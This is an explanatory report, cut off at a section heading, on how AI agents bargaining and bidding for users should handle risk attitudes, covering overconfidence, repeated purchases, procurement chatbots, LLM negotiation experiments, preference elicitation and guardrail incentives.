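Caution makes a deal more likely, though a user who is overconfident about the other side's limit is less likely to get one. Suppose the user would pay up to $10,000 for a car and can make one final offer. The lowest price the seller would accept is equally likely to be anything from $8,000 to $10,000. A risk-neutral user does best by offering $9,000, which succeeds half the time and gains her $500 on average. A cautious user, whose utility is her gain to the power 2/3, offers $9,200, which succeeds 60% of the time.

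Suppose a risk-neutral user feels sure the seller's limit is between $7,500 and $8,500. She offers $8,500, believing it can't fail. In fact it fails three times out of four, and her average gain falls to $375. The seller can make the same mistake about her. If he is sure she will pay $9,800 and insists on it, while she insists on $8,500, the talks may fail even though both would have preferred $9,000 to no deal.

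Bargainers can also be overconfident about what will happen if the talks fail. Dickinson gives the example of a dispute that will pay a bargainer either $100 or $200, with equal chances, unless the two sides settle. The table gives the lowest settlement that four bargainers would accept. The cautious ones have the square-root curve, and the optimistic ones think the chance of $200 is 54%.

| Bargainer | Lowest acceptable settlement |
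|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, correct about the odds | $150 |
| Cautious, correct about the odds | $146 |
| Cautious and optimistic | $150 |
| Risk-neutral and optimistic | $154 |

A cautious optimist behaves like someone with no bias. If her agent corrected her caution but not her optimism, it would hold out for $154 and miss settlements that an unbiased bargainer would accept.

Dickinson measured risk aversion and optimism in 63 pairs of subjects. In some rounds, a random draw decided the outcome if a pair failed to agree. The subjects had seen 100 sample draws, and the average draw was 500. When the draws varied widely, buyers, who wanted a low number, expected an average of 467, while sellers, who wanted a high one, expected 537. The more optimistic pairs were significantly more likely to end in dispute. Risk aversion had no significant effect on disputes, though there was some evidence that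 it led sellers to settle for less.

In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave half of their 190 subjects an easy quiz and the other half a hard one. On average, the easy quiz led subjects to overrate themselves and the hard one led them to underrate themselves. Pairs then had ten minutes to divide a sum that depended on how well they had done together. Talks failed in 15% of pairs after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one.

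Pairs had either 20 or 39 Swiss francs to divide. After the easy quiz, 28% of the pairs dividing 20 francs failed to reach agreement, while all the pairs dividing 39 francs agreed. The subjects were overconfident about how much they had contributed, not directly about how much the other side would concede. But the results suggest that an agent should be most careful about a user's overconfidence when there is little to share.

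A wrong belief about the other side's limit can cause an impasse, but it can also lead to a deal at a worse price, which is harder to notice. In three studies of haggling, Larrick and Wu found that negotiators tend to underestimate how much there was to share, and so overestimate the proportion they won. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* attributes this to uneven feedback. A buyer who overestimates how far the seller will lower the price gets refused and revises her estimate, but one who underestimates it makes an offer the seller gladly accepts, and never learns of her mistake. The Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* gives the example of a seller, Jill, who would have accepted $150 less than the buyer paid.

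An agent that learns only from its own completed deals could develop the same bias. It would do better to use outside evidence on what sellers accept, and to test its estimates occasionally when a refusal would do little harm. Correcting its user's beliefs may also save deals. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which people's judgments of fairness favoured their own side. This bias caused impasses, and reducing it made them less common.

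### Hiding caution and appointing a bolder representative

If the other side would give a risk-neutral user $50 and a cautious one $40, the cautious user gains $10 by passing as risk-neutral. Crawford and Varian studied this incentive in 1979, using a model in which each side reports a utility curve, nobody may claim to be risk-seeking, and Nash's solution divides the money according to the reports. Each side does best to report that it is risk-neutral, whatever the other reports, so they split the money equally, at $50 each. Osborne cites several other studies, including Joel Sobel's work of 1981, that found an advantage in pretending to be less cautious.

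Seeming bold is not always the best policy. In Osborne's own model, when bargainers could choose their opening demands, bold ones could benefit from seeming more cautious than they were. The best choice depends on how the other side responds to an opponent it thinks is cautious.

A user can also appoint someone bolder to bargain for her. Thomas Schelling's 1956 *An Essay on Bargaining* describes two ways this could help. She can give a representative instructions that the other side can see he can't change, so pressing him for concessions is pointless. Or she can use a representative who has his own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

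Software could fill either role, but only if the other side believes the user won't step in and soften its demands. Firmness also risks losing the deal. Suppose the user could have a guaranteed $40 but appoints an agent that will accept nothing below $50. A risk-neutral user gains from this if the other side gives in more than 80% of the time. The user with utility x^(2/3) needs it to give in more than 86% of the time. If the other side's agent also insists on more than half, there will be no deal.

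An agent can take too much risk for its user even if the talks never fail. Suppose a user appoints a risk-seeking agent to bargain with a risk-neutral opponent, and the two sides can agree on a lottery. Nash's solution is then a coin toss for the whole $100. That is worth $35.36 to the user, less than the $40 she would have got by bargaining for herself.

### Accepting an offer without revealing the attitude

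An agent should consider its user's attitude to risk when deciding which offers to accept, because that attitude affects how much each offer is worth to her. It should not let her attitude show in what it asks for, how quickly it concedes or what it tells the other side. If the agent passes on a remark such as "she really doesn't want to lose this one", the other side can use it to take part of her share of the gains from the deal.

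In principle, then, the agent could bargain as if the user were risk-neutral, while still accepting the offers a cautious user would accept. Whether this works depends on whether the existing offer stays open when the agent asks for more. Suppose the other side has offered the user $40, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side would agree to $50. If the other side refuses, it will either keep the $40 offer open or end the negotiation.

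A risk-neutral user should ask for $50 if the overall chance of a walkout is below 12.5%. The user with utility x^(2/3) should ask only if it is below 8%. At 5%, both should ask, so the agent can ask for $50 without going against the cautious user's attitude to risk. At 10%, asking raises her average result by $1 but leaves her $1.18 worse off by her own valuation, so the agent can hide her caution only by taking a risk she would refuse.

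The two decisions are therefore easiest to separate when offers stay open. If a supplier's quote is valid for thirty days, the agent can usually ask for a discount on the first day and accept the original price on the last. They are hardest to separate near a deadline or after a final offer, when any counteroffer may end the talks. The agent should then follow the user's attitude to risk, even if accepting quickly shows that she is cautious. In a one-off sale, the other side learns this too late to use it.

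If the other side will meet the same agent again, it can exploit a user's caution even when that caution appears only at the end of a negotiation. Suppose a company has $100 to divide with each of thousands of users of one agent, and learns that most are cautious and eventually accept $40, while the rest reject anything below $50. Offering $50 earns the company $50 from every user, while offering $40 and refusing to move earns it $60 from each cautious user and nothing from the others. The $40 offer earns more in total if more than five-sixths of the users are cautious, however boldly the agent bargains beforehand.

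Such an agent protects its cautious users only as long as enough of its other users are truly willing to walk away from a deal. A cautious user may be tempted to tell the agent that they are bolder than they are, but it would then turn down offers they wanted to accept.

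## Buying for a firm and buying many times

A firm that repeatedly buys the same kind of thing has less reason to be cautious about each purchase than a person who buys once. Suppose the $80 lens is one of 100 that a camera-repair firm bids for in a year, each time against two new rivals like those described earlier. If the firm bids $53.33 every time, it earns $1,707 on average, with a standard deviation (how far results typically fall from the average) of $128. If it bids $60, it earns $1,620 on average, with a standard deviation of $78.

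Average profit grows in proportion to the number of lots, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. At the $53.33 bid, the standard deviation is 75% of the average profit for one lot and 7.5% for 100. The $60 bid still gives a steadier total, but there is little risk left to remove. It lowers the chance of earning less than $1,500 over the year from about 6% to about 5%, and costs the firm $87 on average.

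### Narrow framing

A buyer who thinks about one lens at a time may never notice this. Narrow framing means judging a risk by itself when it is one of many. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that narrow framing makes people too cautious because they overlook how risks average out.

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin toss that would either win him $200 or cost him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) uses the story to show how repeating a favorable bet reduces the chance of losing money overall. Over 100 tosses, the colleague would gain $5,000 on average. He would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer tosses, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300.

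Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses he would refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. The same reasoning rules out the ninety-ninth toss, and so on down to the first. He could be consistent by refusing the whole series or by accepting the single toss.

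Matthew Rabin proved a result in 2000 that gives a reason to accept the single toss. Suppose that, at any level of wealth, a person would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse any even bet that could cost her $100, however much she could win. Her refusal of the small bet implies that an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value to her whenever she becomes $21 richer. Because she would refuse that bet at every level of wealth, these drops compound. Once she was $1,000 richer, a dollar would matter only about 1% as much to her, and no prize could make up for losing $100. This is called a calibration result because it uses choices about small bets to work out what the same utility curve implies about large ones.

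Defenders of small-scale caution reply that people judge a bet by gains and losses from their current position, not by their total wealth. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains refuses to risk $10 for $11, because the loss feels like $20. But she will risk $100 for anything over $200, so her caution about small bets does not lead to absurd caution about larger ones. The reply depends on her reference point moving as her wealth changes. Giving up expected utility is not enough, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to other general theories of choice under risk.

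Reference points help explain why people refuse small bets, but they don't show that a firm should refuse them. Rabin and Bazerman accept that a traveller who would be miserable driving a rental car without full insurance may be right to buy it, even at a bad price. They doubt that the leaders of an organization should let such feelings cost it money. The repair firm's owners see a yearly total and don't feel the loss of each lens.

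An agent can show that total to the person instructing it. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler offered students a series of 150 bets that would earn $6 on average, with a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. Only 49% accepted, and on average the students put the chance of a loss at 1 in 4. When students saw a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. This suggests that most of the refusals came from misjudging the odds, which an agent could correct without overruling anyone's taste for risk.

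### The employee and the firm

When an employee instructs the agent, the user is the firm, but the attitude to risk in the instructions may be the employee's own. Suppose the repair firm's buyer expects trouble from her manager whenever she fails to get a lens, and would give up $10 of the firm's money to avoid it. Winning is worth $90 to her, the firm's $80 plus $10 for avoiding blame. Two-thirds of $90 is $60, so fear of blame leads to the same bid as the risk aversion, regret and miscounting in the earlier example.

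Unlike risk aversion, this fear does not fade over 100 lots, because each lost lens brings new blame. It would also remain under second-price rules, where she would bid $90 and sometimes pay more than the lens is worth to the firm. The same bids would be right if each missing lens really cost the firm $10 in idle workshop time. The agent can't tell from her bids which is true, so it has to find out whether losing a lens would hurt her or the firm. Fear of blame can also lower her bids, if her manager judges her on how little she pays.

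Rabin and Bazerman recall a saying from when IBM dominated the computer business, "No one was ever fired for buying an IBM computer". A purchasing manager who bought a cheaper brand would save the firm money if it worked, but take the blame if it didn't. Senior managers can have the same fear. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020) suggests they may worry that a single failed project could become a reason to replace them. So if an agent asks the employee's boss instead, the answer may reflect the boss's own fear.

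The best evidence that managers are too cautious about single projects is a survey of 1,500 executives in 90 countries, described in McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*. The executives considered an investment that would have been worth making even with a 75% risk of loss. Most would accept a risk of only 1% to 20%, and their answers hardly changed when the investment was ten times smaller. The choices were hypothetical, and McKinsey sells advice on such decisions. Still, a firm can absorb a small loss much more easily than a large one, so answers that barely depend on the investment's size are unlikely to reflect the firm's interests.

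McKinsey also gives the example of a typical manager who can invest $50 million in a project with equal chances of returning nothing or a large sum. A risk-neutral manager would need that sum to be at least $100 million, but the typical manager wants almost $170 million. Pooling ten projects lowers the figure to $103 million. A drop that large makes sense if the manager spreads the $50 million over ten small projects. Ten projects of the original size would make an overall loss less likely, but would also put ten times as much money at risk.

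One remedy is to judge people on many results at once. Some oil and gas companies reward executives for the combined performance of as many as 20 wells, and McKinsey finds that these executives are closer to risk-neutral. McKinsey also suggests that firms require risk neutrality for any investment smaller than 5% to 10% of the total investment budget. A firm could write a similar threshold into its agent's mandate, the recorded instructions and limits under which the agent acts.

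However, an agent that corrects a manager's caution but trusts her forecasts could approve projects that lose money on average. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that treating each project as unique also makes forecasts too optimistic, because planners ignore how similar projects turned out.

Differences in employees' attitudes to risk also cost a firm money. Suppose one buyer bids $53.33 on each of 100 lenses and a colleague bids $60 on each of another 100. Together they earn $3,327 on average, with a standard deviation of $150. If both had bid $58, they would have earned slightly more on average, $3,330, with less risk, a standard deviation of $133. According to Rabin and Bazerman, it is almost always possible to improve both profit and risk in this way when someone's attitude to risk varies from one decision to the next. An agent would remove this waste if it applied a single attitude across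 the firm instead of copying each buyer's.

### When the firm should be cautious

Risks average out only if they are independent. Suppose the firm must submit all 100 bids on the same day, against the same two rivals, each of whom makes the same bid on every lens. The firm will then win either all the lenses or none. Average profits are the same as before, but the $53.33 bid now has a 36% chance of winning nothing, compared with 19% for the $60 bid. A firm that could not operate that year without lenses would have good reason to bid $60.

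Repetition also helps only those who can afford to keep going. Someone with $300 who kept taking Samuelson's bet would have a 24% chance of running out of money, even though every toss was in their favour. With $1,000, the chance would be below 1%. Rabin and Bazerman therefore make an exception for risks that threaten a firm's survival. They also argue that shareholders care little about one firm's risks because they usually own shares in many. That argument doesn't apply to a family whose savings are all in one business.

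A limited purchasing budget, by contrast, can be a reason to bid less. If the repair firm has $3,000 for its 100 auctions and bids $60 in each, it will almost certainly run out of money after 50 wins, for a profit of $1,000. If it bids $51, it will win about 56 lenses within the budget and make a profit of about $1,630. A buyer who raised her bids to be safe would leave the firm with fewer lenses.

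A choice that looks cautious may also reflect an accurate view of the costs. Suppose a factory can buy parts for $10,000 from a supplier that delivers late 5% of the time, or for $10,800 from one that delivers late 1% of the time. A late delivery stops production and costs $40,000. Including that risk, the cheaper supplier costs $12,000 on average and the reliable one $11,200. A buyer who chooses the reliable supplier is saving money, and an agent that saw only the prices would be wrong to correct her. If a late delivery cost only $15,000, the averages would be $10,750 and $10,950. She would then be paying an extra $200 on average for a lower risk of delay, which would make sense only if the factory could not easily afford the $15,000 loss.

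### Agents that already buy for firms

Walmart's negotiating chatbot, built by the company Pactum, is the best-documented case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring people to negotiate would have cost more than it gained. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that 64% of suppliers in the pilot reached a deal, against a goal of 20%, and that deals took 11 days on average and saved 1.5%. Later figures show 68% of suppliers reaching a deal and savings of 3%.

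Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3% savings figure to Pactum, which has an interest in reporting a high number. The savings also don't show that the chatbot bargains better than a skilled buyer, because many of these suppliers had not faced any negotiation before. But the setting suits a nearly risk-neutral agent, because Walmart has thousands of small contracts and no single failure can do it much harm.

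Walmart sets precise limits on what its chatbot may concede. Within those limits, the chatbot agrees terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, according to Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025). At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement, and the telecom company Vodafone uses a system that leaves critical decisions to people. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes the contracts that AI agents negotiate as binding and says that companies' rules for overseeing the agents are still catching up.

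### A test without guardrails

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) removed such limits and approvals to see how AI models bargain by themselves. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who could make a product for $30 a unit negotiated with a buyer who could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

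Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can at every stage, given what it can infer from the other's offers. Both sides in this benchmark maximize expected profit, which shrinks with each round of delay. They would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit before counting delay. After counting it, they kept 66%, compared with 96% in equilibrium. That loss depends on the experiment's steep penalties, which cut the value of a deal by 10% to 60% per round. Rounds between real agents take seconds, so delay should cost a firm much less unless a human has to approve each round.

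The prompts told the agents to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. One side nevertheless accepted a loss in 19.2% of the negotiations by the weakest three models, compared with 0.6% for the middle three and 0.0% for the strongest three. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason before answering, usually because the buyer overestimated its revenue. Even the strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer the best available, so the main danger is choosing an old or cheap model. A firm can't average out these errors by making many purchases, because each error loses money, but a simple program can check each contract's expected profit before the agent signs.

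The agents' prompts, which stated how much each side lost by waiting, also affected who got the better deal. Buyers got 40% of the joint profit when they were impatient and the seller was patient, and 71% when this was reversed. The equilibrium shares were 13% and 91%, so the agents responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split. Liang and Xu could explain only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of what they could explain.

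A firm can describe its agent as more or less patient than the firm itself is. When delay was moderately costly to the seller, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt described them as more patient than the firm was. When delay cost little, five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt described them as less patient. A firm would therefore have to test the setting for its own model and role. In these negotiations, each agent knew the other's stated patience, whereas a real supplier would have to guess it from the agent's offers.

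## Finding out the user's attitude to risk

The lens bidder's agent could work out that $60 was her best bid because it knew that her utility was her profit to the power 2/3. No real user will give an agent such a formula, so the agent has to estimate the user's attitude to risk from what they write, what they choose, how they describe themselves and what they have done before.

Written instructions take little effort and can cover anything the user can put into words, including her reasons. But "I would hate to lose it" can mean several things, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that language models overgeneralize from instructions. An agent told to be careful when buying a house might be just as careful when buying printer paper.

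The user's choices between lotteries give the agent numbers it can put into a formula. The odds are stated, so a wrong belief about rival bidders can't affect her choices. A questionnaire might ask her to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. This takes seconds but gives only a rough ranking. Her past behavior involves real stakes, but records seldom show which options she rejected, and her old bids depend on both her tastes and her beliefs about rivals.

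### Estimating a risk parameter from two choices

Suppose the agent offers the lens bidder either a sure $40 or a 50% chance of $100. If her utility is x^r, she likes the two equally when

40^r = 0.5 × 100^r

This gives r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 0.76. She takes the sure $40, so her r is lower than that. The agent then reduces the sure amount to $30, for which the dividing line is 0.58, and she takes the gamble. Her r is therefore between 0.58 and 0.76. With the earlier bidding formula, b = 2v / (2 + r), this range gives bids between about $58 and $62, and its midpoint gives a bid of $60.

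The estimate depends on the assumed shape of her utility curve. A user who values every dollar equally, but treats a 50% chance as if it were 35%, would give the same two answers, but her best bid might be different. People also contradict themselves, for example by taking a sure $30 after turning down a sure $40. If the agent observes more of her choices, it can allow for this by assuming that she usually picks the option she values more but sometimes picks the other, especially when she values them almost equally. It then looks for the r that makes her choices most probable.

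### Choices compared with written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people communicate their attitude to risk better by making choices or by writing instructions. The 267 subjects, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could see these choices while they wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from either the first 13 choices or the prompt. The predictions could determine a subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

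The agent that saw the subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent that saw the prompt predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the subject predicted 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt added six. Much of the apparent accuracy came from easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better and the two informed agents were right 99% and 95% of the time. On hard questions, they were right 69% and 66% of the time.

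Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard expected-utility model, with one risk parameter per subject, to the same 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new choices and Claude predicted 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For choices this simple, a builder could, without losing accuracy, use a formula that anyone can inspect.

Two choices were enough to match the average prompt if they came from the hard questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from expected utility. Two easy choices brought the match rate to only 68%. An agent learns little about a particular user from a question that almost everyone answers the same way.

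The prompts did worse mainly because subjects struggled to describe their preferences. When Claude wrote a prompt from a subject's 13 choices, an agent using that prompt scored 73%. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. An agent could therefore draft a description from a few choices and ask the user to correct it. The quality of the draft depends on the model, as prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the subjects' own.

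Both methods worked less well for people who showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose a user prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, which shouldn't change the user's preference under expected utility theory. Ellis and Huang gave subjects four opportunities to show reversals of this general type. A quarter of them showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Each reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent with the prompt and a 2.6-point drop for the agent with the choices. Such users may find their preferences harder to write down, because they would have to explain how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value money.

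The choices worked better for 46% of subjects, the prompt for 28%, and the rest tied. When subjects had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. An agent's builder should therefore measure which method works better for a user, perhaps by holding back a few of her choices and trying to predict them, rather than ask her which she trusts.

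A builder who gives the agent both kinds of information also has to decide which the agent should follow when they conflict. When they favored different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

A high match rate does not show that an agent serves its user well. A prediction counts as correct whenever it matches what the subject did, even if she misread the question. An agent that learned from the past bids of the lens bidder who miscounts her rivals would match her perfectly by bidding $60 every time, and would lose her 87 cents per auction. A match rate also doesn't show whether an Allais reversal is a mistake.

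### How well different measures agree

Ellis and Huang used lotteries to predict choices between similar lotteries a few minutes later. Predicting how the same person would want to bid on a lens is harder, because people's measured attitudes to risk depend on the method used to measure them. In 2017, Pedroni and colleagues compared six methods and found that the results varied substantially between them, even after allowing for measurement error and for how good people were with numbers.

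*The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) describes that work and reports a similar test with 198 students and four methods. Holzmeister and Stefan turned each answer into a range for the risk parameter, as in the two-choice example. A student's attitude was stable in fewer than half of the comparisons between two methods, and the variation resembled what random choices would produce. Yet students tended to rate their choices as riskier in the tasks where the estimates showed them taking more risk. They seem to have known that their risk-taking varied, so the variation may not be simple confusion.

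For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk preference. Scores on behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, had an average correlation of only 0.06 with self-reports and 0.08 with each other. Self-reports correlated at 0.20 with each other. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* sets a higher standard, that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. But Frey and colleagues also found a general factor across the self-reports, which was stable when they retested 109 people six months later.

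Behavioral tasks are also noisy. *How to reveal people's preferences* found substantial differences in results within 30 minutes for most of the lottery lists it compared. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. It estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. If the errors are independent, a user would have to do a typical task about five times for her average score to be as reliable as one self-report.

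Noise can't explain all of the disagreement. If a self-report and a task with those reliabilities measured the same attitude, they could correlate at up to 0.39, the square root of 0.61 × 0.25. Frey and colleagues found a far lower average correlation, so the two kinds of measure probably capture different things.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives some reason not to dismiss lotteries as a way to measure attitudes to risk. Any test of whether preferences are stable depends on assumptions about noise. In the paper's data, people's choices between lotteries correlated highly with the values they put on those lotteries. Even there, an analysis using richer data found substantial inconsistency.

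### Starting broad and adjusting

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting an agent to users' choices between hypothetical lotteries, partly because people underestimate how cautious they would be with a lot of real money at stake. They would start with the 0-to-10 question and sort users into five broad classes. In their example, a travel agent gets users to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour before if they answer 9 or 10. The agent then adjusts to each user's behavior and feedback, but only within that area of the user's life.

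In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's answers to a general question about their willingness to take risks predicted how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs. A single factor explained about 60% of the variation in their attitudes to risk across areas such as driving, health and money. Because it left about 40% unexplained, an agent should not assume that someone who arrives late at airports also wants to take risks in auctions.

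This advice conflicts less with Ellis and Huang's results than it seems to, because their subjects chose for real money and the agents had to predict choices of the same kind. A bidding agent can meet both conditions by letting the user choose between bids. It could show the lens bidder how often each of several bids would win and how much profit each would leave her, then place the one she picked.

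### Fitting language models to individuals

Many agents will rely on a language model to interpret the user's attitude to risk, and models respond readily to a simple label. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), researchers told three models to answer a questionnaire as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking person. The average risk scores were close to 10 for the risk-averse person, close to 20 for the risk-neutral person and in the high 30s for the risk-seeking person.

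Models can respond to a risk label without applying it correctly. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid in second-price auctions, where attitudes to risk should make no difference. Telling the models to be risk-averse increased their average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and telling Claude to be risk-seeking made it overbid by 8.40. A label can also have too little effect. In the auction task of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), a risk-averse instruction hardly changed the minimum prices that models set, apparently because the models were already cautious. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models' own attitudes cover only a narrow part of the human range, so a model's defaults may serve users near the extremes worst.

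Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked two small models to infer attitudes to risk from 400 descriptions of invented people. One model, Llama 3 8B, labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but 24.5% of the men. Research also finds that women are more risk-averse than men on average, but an agent that treated its users this way would mostly be acting on a stereotype. On a harder task, which measured how each invented person weighed gains, losses and probabilities, the models gave nearly the same answers for everyone. Liu and colleagues then trained models to prefer statements that matched each person's label, and report that this improved the results. But the labels came from a model's own classifications, so the improvement is not evidence that the trained models captured any real person's attitude.

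Other researchers build "digital twins", models meant to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an effort to make models behave more like people by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. It also describes later work in which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error because they stayed close to the average person. A provider that claims to have fitted an agent to its user should therefore report how much better the agent predicts her choices than one that knows nothing about her, as Ellis and Huang did with their 65% baseline.

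### Why a user might mislead her own agent

The user may do better if her agent doesn't know her true attitude to risk, although this section has so far assumed that she wants it to. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users whose agents play against each other repeatedly and learn from the results. The agents minimize regret in the technical sense, which means that over time each earns about as much as it could have by repeating its best single action.

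In one of their games, two firms sell the same product and their agents decide how much to make. Scaled up to whole numbers, the price is $120 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs either firm $60. If the firms report costs of c₁ and c₂ to their agents, the first firm's agent learns to produce

(120 + c₂ − 2c₁) / 3

and the second firm's agent does the same with the costs swapped. When both firms are honest, each agent makes 20 units, the price is $80 and each firm earns $400.

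If the first firm tells its agent that a unit costs only $45, its agent makes 30 units, and the other agent learns to cut back to 15. The price falls to $75, but the first firm earns 30 × $15 = $450, while the other earns $225. The lie makes the first firm's agent produce more than the most profitable amount given the other agent's output, but the firm still gains because the other agent produces less.

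The other firm can lie as well. If both report $48, neither can gain by changing its report. Each agent then makes 24 units, the price is $72 and each firm earns $288, instead of the $400 each would earn if both were honest.

A report about risk can work in the same way, as it did for the firms in Bichler and colleagues' model that gave their bidding agents risk-seeking settings. But an agent that later relied on a false report for another purpose could do serious damage. For example, the agent of the firm that claimed a cost of $45 might accept an order at $50 a unit, and the firm would lose $10 on each.

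### When honesty is the user's best policy

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general condition for when a user does best by reporting honestly to her agent, holding the other agents' behavior fixed. Each report she could make leads the agent to take some action, so by choosing a report she chooses among these reachable actions. Dube defines the agent's within-range regret as the difference between what the user would get from the best reachable action and what she gets by reporting honestly. This is the most she can gain by lying, so honesty is optimal exactly when an honest report leads to the best reachable action.

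A user's incentive to misreport her value for an item depends on how her agent works as well as on the auction's rules. If the agent simply bids the value she reports, she should be honest in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction she should report a lower value, because an honest report would leave her no profit when she won. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite for agents that learn from repeated auctions, whose users do best to be honest under first-price rules and gain by misreporting under second-price rules.

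Dube then considers guardrails, rules that restrict an agent to some of the actions it could already reach. Suppose that, before the guardrail is added, one reachable action is better for the user than all the others. The guardrail is:

- *binding* if an honest report now produces some action other than that best one
- *truthful* if an honest report is optimal among the actions still reachable
- *capability-preserving* if some report still produces the best action

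Dube's trilemma is that no guardrail can be binding, truthful and capability-preserving at once. The proof is that if the best action is still reachable but an honest report doesn't produce it, some dishonest report does, so the user gains by making it.

This matters for any agent that corrects its user's attitude to risk. The guitar buyer with the square-root curve values the guitar at $1,000 and wants to bid $667. Suppose her agent corrects for her caution by bidding half the value she reports. If she is honest, it bids $500. If she says the guitar is worth $1,333, it bids the $667 she wanted. She therefore has a reason to lie, and if she does, the correction doesn't change her bid. If the agent later used the false value in a second-price auction, she could pay up to $333 more than the guitar is worth to her.

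The agent could remove her reason to lie by never bidding more than $500, whatever she reported, but it then couldn't make the bid she prefers.

Dube tested the effect on 25 language models from five providers. Each bid in a first-price auction for a client who valued the item at between $100 and $300. Dube then applied a rule, unknown to the model, that cut the part of any bid above $40 by 60%. If the client valued the item at $200, a model would typically bid $100, which the rule would cut to $64. For every model, the client could gain by exaggerating. The average gain was $5.79 for most models, about 15% of what the best bids would have earned. Because Dube imposed the rule, this result follows almost entirely from arithmetic once a model bids sensibly. It does not show that providers' real safeguards have the same effect.

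With all 25 models, a strict $40 limit removed the gain from lying but cost the client $16.20 on average. Dube also let five of the models choose from four permitted bids, including the best one. Four of the models chose the best bid when the client was honest, so exaggerating to them gained nothing. When Dube instead told the five models the formula for the reduction and asked them to allow for it, two did so accurately and three overcorrected.

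## Telling a preference from a mistake

An agent that knows its user's attitude to risk precisely may still not know whether that attitude is a mistake. Against two rivals, the cautious lens bidder and the one who miscounts her rivals make the same bids, but only the one who miscounts would want the agent to bid less.

A mistake here means a failure by the user's own standards, not a departure from risk neutrality. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. The paper avoids the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for a person who finds calculation tiring. This reason matters less for an agent, which can calculate with almost no effort.

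### Why behavior is not enough

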